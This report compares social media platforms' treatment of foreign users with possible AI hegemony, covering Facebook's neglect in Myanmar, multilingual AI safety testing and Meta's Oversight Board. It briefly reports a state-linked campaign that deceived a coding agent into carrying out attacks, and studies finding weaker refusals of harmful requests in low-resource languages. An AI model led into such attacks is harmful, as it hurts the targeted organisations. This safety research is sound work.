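# How far social media platforms are a guide to AI hegemony for people outside the dominant country

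## What is being compared, and what makes a precedent a good guide

AI hegemony is when one state, together with the firms under its law, controls the most capable AI to such a degree that other countries must adapt to its decisions. Most writing on the subject is about what governments, such as those of France or India, should build, buy or bargain for, but AI hegemony also affects ordinary people. Kenya, for example, has no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), so companies in California decide what the best American models cost a bookkeeper in Nairobi, how well they handle Swahili and which requests they refuse. The US government can decide whether she may use them at all. She can't change any of these decisions by voting in Kenyan elections.

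Most of the world is in her position. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) divides countries into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all the others. Compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) is concentrated in the same two countries. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the United States has about 75% of it, China 15% and the European Union 5%. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own, though several together could preserve some real choice. The dominant state's *foreign subjects* are the people outside it who live with the effects of its AI power but have no vote over it, whether or not they ever use an AI product.

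For two decades, companies governed mainly from the United States have set rules for billions of social media users abroad. This record, the *platform precedent*, is an obvious basis for forecasting how foreign subjects will fare under AI hegemony, and it seems to offer three lessons. First, the companies spent too little money and attention on foreign users. Second, review of the companies' decisions was voluntary and weak. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on contested moderation decisions, exists because Meta chose to create it. Third, host states (states where people use a service but whose law does not govern the company's headquarters) pushed back with some success, as the European Union did with the Digital Services Act, a law that requires audits of social media companies. Appel (2024) argues in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that such experience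 can save AI regulators time and help them avoid mistakes.

To know which outcomes of social media will recur with AI, one has to know what caused them, and there is no reason to expect the same cause for each. From the outcomes alone, a pessimist can predict bad service and no remedy, while an optimist can conclude that a determined government can win concessions from a foreign company.

### Open sale, licensed access and a decisive lead

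The answer also depends on how far the hegemony goes. Under *open sale*, anyone may buy the best models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable, then one of the company's two most advanced models, as a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users. Under open sale, the bookkeeper's grievances are those of a customer with no influence over the company. For example, Anthropic decided to keep Fable customers' data for thirty days so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. She can accept that, go without, or choose another company's model. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes the choice of model for African developers as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

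*Licensed access* begins when the home state, the state whose law governs the supplier, decides who may buy. The Biden administration drew up such a scheme in January 2025. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, it placed the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under arms embargo faced near-total restriction, and all other countries, including Kenya, faced caps on imported computing power. The Trump administration rescinded the scheme in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The legal authority behind it remained, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to require licences for any foreigner's access to two Anthropic models. Within three weeks, the department dropped the requirement for the more widely used model.

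How much a refusal hurts depends on the gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the frontier premium. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.) If the premium is small, Kenya loses little by losing its licence, but if it is large, every ministry in Nairobi has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Chatham House says this kind of alignment leaves a junior partner little room for manoeuvre when the superpower's priorities shift, and puts it under pressure to adopt the superpower's standards, regulations and values even where they conflict with preferences at home.

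A *decisive lead* is an advantage too large for others to resist or match. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short working note, gives an unusually concrete example. In its scenario, a project builds AI with general human-level ability, which then speeds up further progress so much that nobody can catch up. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building comparable AI by sabotage, persuasion or force. By then it would hardly matter whether the bookkeeper was a customer, because her own government could no longer protect her from decisions made elsewhere.

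Forethought presents this as speculation and says it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the leap in capability is. Other countries might also prevent it by threatening war or withholding parts needed for chipmaking. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* goes further, arguing that leading powers will keep depending on outside resources and other players, even as the gap between them and middle powers may grow. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many leaders of frontier labs expect the current approach of larger models and more computing power to keep working, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years; other researchers are more sceptical. Unlike open sale and licensed access, which have both happened already, a decisive lead is a forecast. The platform record is also least useful for this degree, because no social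 media company has ever left foreign governments unable to defend themselves.

It seems reasonable to treat a state and its firms as a single holder of power, even though they often quarrel. Anthropic, for example, publicly disagreed with the June order but complied the same day. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling in its own right, because its government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does and can take it over. This seems right, and it is a reason to define hegemony by which country's law governs the developer.

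### Who is entitled to a say

Something seems wrong with the bookkeeper's position even when the decisions go her way. It is hard to say what, partly because of an old puzzle about democracy. A democracy lets the people decide, but a vote cannot settle who the people are, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, traces the puzzle's usual name, the boundary problem, to Frederick Whelan in 1983. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, examine the two classic answers. The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the *all-subjected principle* to everyone subject to the law in question.

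The all-affected and all-subjected principles lead to different conclusions about a translator in Accra who has never used an AI product. American regulators clear a new model for sale abroad, her clients buy it, and her income halves. She had a claim to a say in the regulators' decision under the all-affected principle, but not under the all-subjected principle, because the rule placed obligations on an American company and none on her.

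Taken strictly, the all-affected principle gives almost everyone a vote on almost everything, since large decisions affect people everywhere and it is hard to know in advance whom. The all-subjected principle is tidier, but philosophers disagree about what makes someone subject to a law. Some say it takes coercion, while others think the law need only make demands of a person. On either reading, the principle leaves the translator out. Goodin and Arrhenius find serious difficulties in even the best version of the all-subjected principle. They suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it in any case. If they are right, foreign subjects have some claim, though it may be a modest one, such as a right to a hearing rather than an equal vote.

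A vote may be the wrong remedy anyway. Criddle argues in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* that the right to self-determination in international law entitles each national polity to determine the laws and institutions that govern it within its territory. On that view, the translator lacks a Ghanaian government able to set terms for AI in Ghana, and a vote in American elections would be a poor substitute. This gives host states' success against platforms a moral weight beyond any improvement in moderation.

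Both principles concern decisions, whereas *domination*, the central worry of republican political theory, concerns power that its holder may never use. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree when someone has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody exercises it. Rost applies this view to a superintelligent machine with authority over people, and holds that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest what it did. The idea fits a foreign state at least as well. Ross Douthat's Straits Times column *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026) concerns a future in which AI made and regulated in America runs through every economy and Washington controls the "on-off switch". Even if Washington never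 used the switch to interfere with people in other countries, Pettit would still call them unfree.

Governments have spent heavily to avoid depending on a service that another country could cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though a longtime ally, still built its own satellite navigation system, China built another, and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

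### When an outcome carries over

An argument from social media to AI is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: a source case resembles a target case in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or something like it. It is tempting to judge such an argument by counting resemblances, and Appel's comparison lends itself to this. Appel compares generative AI with social media on 21 features and finds them alike on twelve. For instance, both record what users do, moderate content and hide how their algorithms reach decisions. Appel infers that, for regulation, the two differ mostly in degree.

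Counting resemblances fails because a resemblance may have nothing to do with the conclusion. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

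Mary Hesse (1966) listed the features of the source and the target in parallel columns. She called the resemblances across the columns horizontal relations and the connections within each column vertical relations, and she required the vertical relations to be causal. The feature being carried over must be causally linked, in the source, to the features that the two cases share, and no essential part of that causal story may have been shown to be absent from the target. For example, physicists once found it very useful to think of heat as a flowing fluid, but they later discovered that heat is not conserved. Because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, Hesse held that the analogy had become unacceptable. Paul Bartha's later model (2010) keeps the core of Hesse's account but loosens its requirements. He requires a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between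 the shared features and the outcome, and *potential for generalisation*, some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. Whether a difference is critical depends on the outcome in question, so a single difference between platforms and AI can invalidate one lesson without affecting another.

In this report, an outcome from social media counts as a guide to AI only if its cause is also present with AI. Many people who disliked how Facebook treated them stayed on it. An important cause was a network effect, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user because others use it. A Kenyan who left Facebook, for example, lost touch with the cousins who stayed. According to Appel's own list, social media connect users to other users and generative AI does not, so the bookkeeper can switch chatbots without persuading anyone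 to switch with her. That difference outweighs all twelve resemblances, and the Facebook record gives no reason to expect either that she will stay with one chatbot or that leaving it will be easy. AI services may have an exit cost (what a person, firm or state loses by ceasing to use a service) with a different cause, but the evidence for it would have to come from AI.

Appel's main subject, the regulation of content moderation, does better on this test. Both technologies moderate content in ways outsiders cannot inspect, which plausibly leads to the accusations of political bias that both have faced.

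A precedent overstates the risk to foreigners when one of its causes of harm is missing from the new case. It understates the risk when the new case lacks something that limited the harm. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Today's Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, but the ancient planet was probably the better home for life. Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold, so this resemblance weakens the case for life on Mars today. Platforms had a comparable limit on the harm they could do, because they served mainly for social communication and a bad decision in California did most of its damage in that area. Generative AI is general-purpose and has no such limit, which makes the platform record too reassuring.

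This rule may be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. But Franklin could propose an experiment to test his prediction, whereas nobody can try out AI hegemony first and decide afterwards. The platform record is also small, covering a few companies from one country over twenty years. Where the cause of a platform outcome is unclear, the record can still show that the same outcome with AI is worth taking seriously, but not that it is likely.

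### Using AI and being on the receiving end of it

Comparing AI with platforms tends to merge two kinds of exposure. A user depends on a supplier for price, quality, rules and continued service. Other people, like the translator in Accra, have no dealings with the supplier but are affected by what its customers do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a sharper case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The operators, whom the company linked with high confidence to the Chinese state, had deceived its coding agent into carrying out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. The attack did not depend on whether those organisations were Anthropic's customers, so cancelling a subscription would not have protected them.

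Platforms also produced both kinds of exposure, since a person with no account could suffer from what others organised online. But the remedies in the platform record belong mostly to users, who can appeal against a decision or move to a rival. Even a host government's bargaining power rests largely on the users and advertisers that a company does not want to lose. Winter-Levy observes that some middle powers are deeply embedded in the AI supply chain while others are "primarily exposed" to the technology's effects. A country in the second group could refuse every American AI product and still face American AI used by competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services. Protection against one kind of exposure can even worsen the other. A licensing rule that keeps a dangerous model away from foreigners may protect a Kenyan bank from some attackers, but it also denies the bank that model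 for its own defence.

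## Neglect of foreign users

In 2014, Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. A second began work in early 2015. By 2018, about 18 million people in Myanmar used the site, and the company still had no employee in the country. Nothing suggests that anyone at Facebook meant to harm those users. *Neglect* here means unintended harm to foreign users that results from a supplier spending too little attention and money on them. Whether the bookkeeper in Nairobi should expect neglect from AI companies depends on why Facebook neglected its users in Myanmar.

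### Why a company stops spending

Keeping a service safe takes almost as much work in a language with few speakers as in one with many. The company has to translate the rules, hire people who know the language and the local politics, and build classifiers, programs that automatically sort posts, for example into hate speech and everything else. According to a company note cited in Platformer's *The tier list*, which is based on internal Facebook documents, it typically took a year to build hate-speech classifiers and improve enforcement once a country became a priority. Burmese was even harder because most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a way of encoding Burmese letters that does not follow the international standard, and this hampered automatic detection.

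The benefit of a safety team to the company depends on the country. The team protects the revenue that users and advertisers bring in, reduces the risk of fines and spares the company bad publicity. These benefits are all worth less in a small, poor country whose government has little influence abroad.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team for one language costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious scandal from 10% to 2%. In a large, rich country, a scandal would cost the company $200 million in lost revenue, fines and bad press. The team saves an expected $16 million a year (8% of $200 million), so the company hires it. In a small, poor country, a scandal would cost the company only $15 million. The same team would save $1.2 million, which is less than its cost, so the company doesn't hire it. This calculation leaves out harm to the residents. If a scandal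 did them $500 million worth of damage, the team would be worth $40 million a year to them, and the company would still not hire it. Where the company does hire a team, it limits the team's size in a similar way, and stops hiring once another reviewer would save it less than her salary.

Facebook described its priorities differently. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company followed the United Nations' guiding principles for business, which ask firms to weigh the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. Whether Facebook put need or profit first should show in countries where the danger is high and the revenue low. In 2020, Facebook put Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia in its highest risk category, yet it had no misinformation classifier for any of them. It also had no hate-speech classifier for Ethiopia, which was sliding into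 civil war. These gaps fit the profit explanation better. However, Facebook also put Iran in the second-highest of its four tiers for election protection, level with Germany, and advertising revenue can hardly be the reason.

### What Facebook spent, and where

The best-known figures come from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed to American regulators in 2021. Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content. About 2.8 million of those hours, or 87%, went on content posted in the United States. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) likewise gives the 13% for the rest of the world as a share of staff hours. People often describe these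 percentages as shares of Facebook's misinformation budget, which confuses working time with spending.

*How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, Washington Post reporting carried by News India Times, describes a 2020 summary in which Facebook budgeted 84% of the money for the United States and 16% for a "Rest of World" category that included India, France and Italy. Fewer than 10% of Facebook's daily users lived in the United States, so the company budgeted at least 47 times as much for each US user as for each user elsewhere.

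That ratio probably exaggerates the usual gap, because it covers only misinformation, in a year with an American presidential election and a pandemic. Some tools built for American users must also have helped English speakers in other countries. Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever replied that the company had made progress, had dedicated teams for countries at heightened risk of violence, and employed native speakers to review content in over 70 languages. TechCentral reported that users were posting in more than 160 languages.

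Other details point to money as a cause. In 2020, Facebook put far more hours into "brand safety" (keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers dislike) than into misinformation outside the United States. In May 2019, an internal note announced that the company would make it harder for users to report hate speech, and would automatically close some reports that few people had seen or that seemed minor. Its author wrote that the company was exceeding its budget for outside reviewers. The author also gave a reason unrelated to cost, which was that reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate-speech reports and could use their time better by looking for worse material themselves.

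India does not fit the theory well, because it was a large and important market for Facebook. The company's main app had 410 million users there, and India was in the top tier for election protection alongside Brazil and the United States. Even so, according to one internal document, Facebook had no algorithm that could detect hate speech in Hindi or Bengali. (The company says it introduced them in 2018 and 2020 respectively.) Some of what went wrong in India was not neglect, and a bigger budget for Hindi would not have fixed it. Employees studied the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu-nationalist group close to the ruling party, and found that its pages spread anti-Muslim material, but they held back from nominating it for sanctions because of "political sensitivities".

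### Myanmar

In 2017, Myanmar's army killed and raped Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, and burned their villages. The United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It judged the company's response slow and ineffective, though improved in the months before the report. The Intercept (2018) recounts that the investigators themselves got a slow and ineffective response when they used the ordinary reporting tool to alert Facebook to a post targeting a human rights defender for supposedly helping them.

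The mission said that how far Facebook posts had led to real-world harm still needed independent study, and it regretted that Facebook could not supply figures for hate speech in Myanmar. Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* reports that UN investigators later analysed 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 and found that the army had secretly run a network of them, many on subjects with no apparent link to the military. So the army and its allies were the source of the hatred, and Facebook's neglect left them free to spread it.

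Facebook commissioned its own study, BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR, a non-profit consultancy that kept editorial control, visited Myanmar twice, consulted around 60 people and interviewed Facebook staff. It stressed that the study was not an audit and that it had not tried to judge how well Facebook carried out its policies. The people it consulted mostly thought Facebook's rules were adequate but its enforcement was not. BSR also warned against overestimating Facebook's part in the abuses, since this could divert attention from the government and the army. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticises the assessment for sidestepping the hard questions that the UN mission had raised. The criticism seems fair, but even this friendlier assessment led Facebook to admit, in Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook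 in Myanmar* (2018), that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough".

Ignorance can't explain the delay. Reuters found that researchers and activists had been warning Facebook since 2013, and that one entrepreneur had given a talk on the problem at its headquarters in 2015. Nor was it mainly a matter of technical difficulty, because the company made rapid progress once it decided to. It had about 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers by June 2018 and 99 by November. Among the posts it acted on as hate speech, the share it had found before any user reported them rose from 13% in late 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018. (This share says nothing about how much hate speech Facebook missed altogether.)

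Facebook now had more to lose by doing nothing in Myanmar. Mark Zuckerberg had promised American senators in April 2018 that the company would hire more Burmese speakers, and the UN's findings brought worldwide condemnation. One person BSR interviewed complained that Facebook cared more about its reputation on Capitol Hill than about solutions in Myanmar. In the invented example, a damning UN report might raise the cost of a scandal in the small country from $15 million to $105 million. The same $3 million team would then save $8.4 million a year, so the company would hire it, but nothing would change for the country next door. A former Facebook employee similarly told the Washington Post that work on Myanmar had become easy to pursue, but there was less incentive to work on lower-profile countries, and many of the measures never reached them. Even Myanmar's improvement was patchy, since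 Facebook still had no misinformation classifier for Burmese in 2020.

### One model, many languages

One reason to expect AI companies to do better is that their fixed cost of covering each language may be lower. A developer trains one model on text in many languages at once, so the Nairobi bookkeeper can write to it in Swahili even if the developer has no Swahili team. Suppose sharing a model cut the yearly cost of covering a language from $3 million to $1 million. The small country in the example would then get its safety team without any scandal, because coverage there saves the company $1.2 million. A smaller country where coverage would save only $400,000 would still not get one.

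Differences in quality between languages do seem to shrink as models grow. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports correctness scores, from 1 to 5, for answers from two sizes of Meta's Llama model. The smaller scored 4.48 in English and averaged 2.67 in low-resource languages (those with little training text). The larger scored 4.80 and 4.01, so the gap shrank from 1.81 points to 0.79.

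Needless refusals have also become rare, at least in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in each of nine languages, and counted a refusal only when a model declined outright and gave no useful information. GPT-4o, the oldest model, refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, which together made up 14 of its about 16 refusals in all nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. By this measure, which does not count wrong answers, the neglect of Swahili speakers was small and has nearly vanished.

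Developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but they do this mostly in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' own industry body, acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in other languages, and then only in a few widely used ones. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Yong and colleagues' 2025 survey of nearly 300 publications, summarised in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), found that safety researchers give minimal attention even to large languages other than English.

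Estimates of how much this matters in practice differ widely. In *LSR* (2026), models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% of matched requests in four West African languages. Government institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere found a much smaller gap in a joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They translated over 6,000 prompts, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Swahili, and had native speakers check the answers. Results in every language came within roughly 10% to 15% of the English ones, and Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as Swahili did. But the institutes ran most tests only once, with few people judging each language, and neither model was near the frontier by the time they published.

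A newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, did better still. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), it refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language configurations tested. However, the paper compares language swaps into Spanish and Chinese, which companies have strong commercial reasons to get right. The result shows that the gap can be closed for big languages, but it is weak evidence about Hausa or Oromo, where the theory predicts that neglect will persist.

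Some of the disagreement may come from how the answers are judged. Researchers usually use another AI model, which may be poor at the same languages as the model it is judging. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares prompts in ten African languages with their English translations. With a baseline evaluator, refusal rates for unsafe prompts were higher in English and low in most of the African languages, with Swahili and Amharic among the few exceptions. Refusal rates in the African languages rose when the researchers used their own evaluator, possibly because it could read longer texts without cutting them off. In the institutes' test, automated judges also disagreed with human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

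One model can serve many languages cheaply, but testing whether it is safe in Telugu takes people who read Telugu, which brings back much of the fixed cost. For the most serious risks, such as biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum wants testers who are both native speakers and experts in the field, but says they are scarce. It suggests sorting languages into tiers, much as Facebook did with countries, with full testing for a high-priority group, basic testing for others and a minimum safety floor for the rest.

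Repairs may at least be easier than they were for Facebook. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests whether models' internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. On a scale from 0.5 (guesswork) to 1 (perfect separation), most languages scored above 0.85. Even where models seldom refused, their internal activity usually separated the two kinds of request well. If that holds for other models, developers need only strengthen the link between detection and refusal, rather than teach a model from scratch what harm looks like in each language, which is a head start Facebook's engineers did not have with Burmese.

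### What customers pay for

Social media companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, and advertisers pay little to reach people with little to spend. The leading generative AI companies, as Appel notes, have so far leaned towards free basic versions with paid subscriptions. A subscriber in Nairobi who pays the same price as one in Ohio is worth the same to the company, and she can cancel if the product works badly in Swahili. This should considerably weaken the neglect of people who can afford a subscription, but those who can't are in roughly the same position as Facebook's users.

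A foreign subscriber pays for the answers she sees, and she will notice a clumsy translation or a silly refusal. She will probably never notice that the same model helps a swindler write convincing Swahili messages to her customers, because the model's safeguards protect other people from its users. Subscription revenue therefore gives a company a good reason to improve accuracy and a much weaker one to test safeguards. Needless refusals are close to zero while safeguards are still uneven, which fits this explanation rather well, but a few studies of different models can't settle the question.

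An AI company and its home state have a selfish reason to maintain some safeguards in foreign languages. Facebook's failure to moderate Burmese mostly harmed people in Myanmar, but anyone with a translation program, including someone planning an attack on Chicago, can exploit a gap in a model's Burmese safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum therefore argues that tests against deliberate abuse should cover more languages than ordinary usage would justify. Unlike with the platforms, foreigners get protection as a by-product of American self-defence.

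It covers only harms that travel, however. A model that writes incitement against an Ethiopian minority in Amharic is no danger to Chicago. The Forum itself says that tests translated from English can miss harms that have no English equivalent, and that what counts as dangerous depends on local institutions and customs. For harms of this local kind, the economics of Facebook in Myanmar apply to AI almost unchanged. The people whom companies consult are often far away, too. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, point out that OpenAI's products were available in over 150 countries when it set up an advisory council on mental health, and that every member was based in North America except for one Briton. (Both writers sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have an interest in the comparison.)

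### People outside the service

Harm to people who never use the service is harder to see with AI than it was with Facebook. Hateful posts have to reach an audience to cause harm, so activists in Yangon could collect them and complain to Facebook for years. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud or write malicious software does so in private, and the victims see only the result. They may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company to complain to. In the espionage campaign described earlier, the supplier, Anthropic, detected the misuse.

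Companies can neglect foreign governments in much the same way. If an American company finds that criminals in Kampala are using its model against Ugandan banks, it can ban their accounts without telling Uganda's police. The Substack writer racheladamsward, in *A World Without Order and the Machine that Runs It*, argues that multinationals treat governments as markets and serve the biggest ones first, so weaker governments may lack the information they need to act on AI misuse. She offers this as a possibility and gives no documented case. It is plausible because keeping a trusted contact in every country's police or cybersecurity agency is another fixed cost, and a company has little incentive to bear it for a government that can neither fine nor embarrass it. The problem can extend to cyber defence when a developer gives only selected organisations early access to a model that finds security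 flaws.

This kind of neglect could be worse than anything in Facebook's record, because nobody outside the company would know about it. Facebook's neglect in Myanmar ended, to the extent that it did, because activists, journalists and the UN could see the posts and make a scandal of them. If outsiders can't see the harm, there is little risk to the company's reputation, however severe the harm is.

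### Too much attention

The opposite fear is that a dominant AI power would take too much interest in foreigners, by watching them or trying to change their minds. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was already collecting foreigners' data from American internet companies. But collecting messages is easier than understanding them. Reading what millions of people wrote in Burmese would have taken many Burmese readers, and Facebook had two in 2015. This neglect gave people in Myanmar a little privacy from Facebook, though not from their own government, whose growing surveillance worried the activists BSR met. A model that reads Burmese well gives Burmese speakers a better service but also removes that privacy.

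Influence also takes less effort, and some of it needs no plan. Appel cites research finding that language models' answers favour Western culture and differ from the opinions found in representative polls. This could nudge foreign users just because nobody adjusted the defaults for them. A government that wanted to persuade foreigners could work through users' private conversations with these models. UN investigators could reconstruct the Myanmar army's campaign from 43 social media pages that had been public, but they would have no such record of what a chatbot told each person separately.

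Neglect and surveillance can easily coexist. An intelligence agency might read every message in Swahili while nobody pays to test whether the model gives dangerous advice in that language. Whether neglect or surveillance should worry the bookkeeper more depends on how far the hegemony goes. Under open sale, the company gains little from watching her in particular, so neglect is the more likely problem. She can expect the model to write decent Swahili, but she should not expect the company to have tested carefully for harms that stay in Kenya, or to tell Kenyan officials about them.

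Licensed access could make neglect worse even before the home state takes any hostile interest in a foreign user. Work on a language pays off over years, and a company will invest less in a market that Washington may close. If there were an even chance of closure, the expected saving that justified a $1 million safety team in the small country would fall from $1.2 million to $600,000, and the company would cut the team. The home state would also have a stronger reason to study foreigners closely, because it would need to decide whom to trust with the models.

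A state with a decisive lead in AI, whose AI did most of its work, could test safeguards in every living language for almost nothing, so cost would no longer excuse neglect. But it would also have little need of foreign customers and little to fear from foreign fines or criticism, which eventually made Facebook act. It would have little economic reason either to neglect foreign users or to protect them, so its treatment of them would depend on what its leaders wanted.

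## Review without power to compel

A company with no commercial reason to protect foreigners may still treat them well if somebody can hold it to account. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as the right of some people to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they haven't. Judging a company requires information, so an accountability arrangement must set a standard, give outsiders information about the company's conduct, and let someone impose a sanction. *Quasi-accountability* has the standard and the information, but the sanction is missing or depends on the company's consent.

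Suppose Facebook deletes the page through which the bookkeeper in Nairobi finds her clients. If Facebook's rules are public, she can argue that she broke none of them, and if it gives its reasons, she can answer them. But if nobody can make Facebook restore the page or pay for her lost business, she can only hope that it reverses the decision.

It also matters who can impose sanctions. Grant and Keohane distinguish between accountability to those who entrusted you with power and accountability to those whom your power affects. World Bank officials consider themselves accountable because they answer to the states that empowered the Bank, while critics call the Bank unaccountable because it does not answer to the people who live with its policies. Similarly, an American AI company could answer fully to its shareholders, Congress and the American courts without being accountable to anyone in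 Nairobi.

### How the Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board is the most serious attempt by a social media company to let outsiders judge it. According to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can ask the Board to overrule the company, and Meta can also refer cases itself. Under the Board's bylaws (2025), a committee of members chooses which cases to hear, using criteria such as importance and value as a precedent. The Board then decides whether Meta kept to its own policies, values and human rights commitments.

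The Oversight Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, but the Board has much less power beyond that post. Under the Board's charter, as quoted by the digital rights law database CYRILLA, Meta undertakes only to analyse whether it is feasible to treat identical posts in similar circumstances the same way. The Board can only recommend changes to Meta's rules, and the company must respond publicly within 60 days but can decline. Even the binding rulings depend on Meta's promise to follow them, though the Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, confirms that the company has kept that promise.

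Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back when it dislikes a decision. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records a further $30 million from Meta, meant to fund the Board through 2027. The Board can therefore rule against Meta without endangering its current budget, but it cannot make Meta pay for 2028.

In 2024, the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. A supreme court also hears few cases, but lower courts must follow its rulings. Meta decides for itself how widely to apply the Board's. People in the European Union can also take ordinary disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. Its rulings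 don't bind the platforms, and RTÉ reported that, by August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the rulings to which it had responded.

The Oversight Board (2026) had 20 members in July. Its bylaws require the members to cover seven regions of the world, including sub-Saharan Africa, and give the Board up to six months to fill a gap. Members vote on new candidates, so the public in those regions has no say in who sits on the Board.

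The appeals come disproportionately from rich countries. In 2024, the United States and Canada accounted for 33% of them and Europe for 25%. Central and South Asia, the region that includes India and its hundreds of millions of Facebook users, accounted for 7%, and sub-Saharan Africa for 3%. These shares don't limit the Board, which chooses its own cases and has taken many from countries such as Iran, Haiti, Peru and Cambodia. But they suggest that the people Facebook served worst were also the least likely to know about the Board or to think an appeal was worth the trouble.

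### What the Board changed abroad

Some of the Board's clearest successes have been for people outside the United States. The Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", once led to more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word. Meta treated it as praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone on the company's list of dangerous people, although Arabic speakers often use it without approval. In 2024, the Board advised Meta to stop removing such posts automatically, and Meta followed most of the advice. The Board's data team later found a 19.5% increase in the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word.

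In another case, the Board persuaded Meta to allow a slogan from the 2022 protests in Iran. Meta had treated it as a death threat against Ayatollah Khamenei, then the country's supreme leader, but protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei". Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.

The Board compared posts before and after each change without a control group, so events in the Middle East may have caused part of both increases. But Meta did change both rules, and it probably would not have done so then without the Board.

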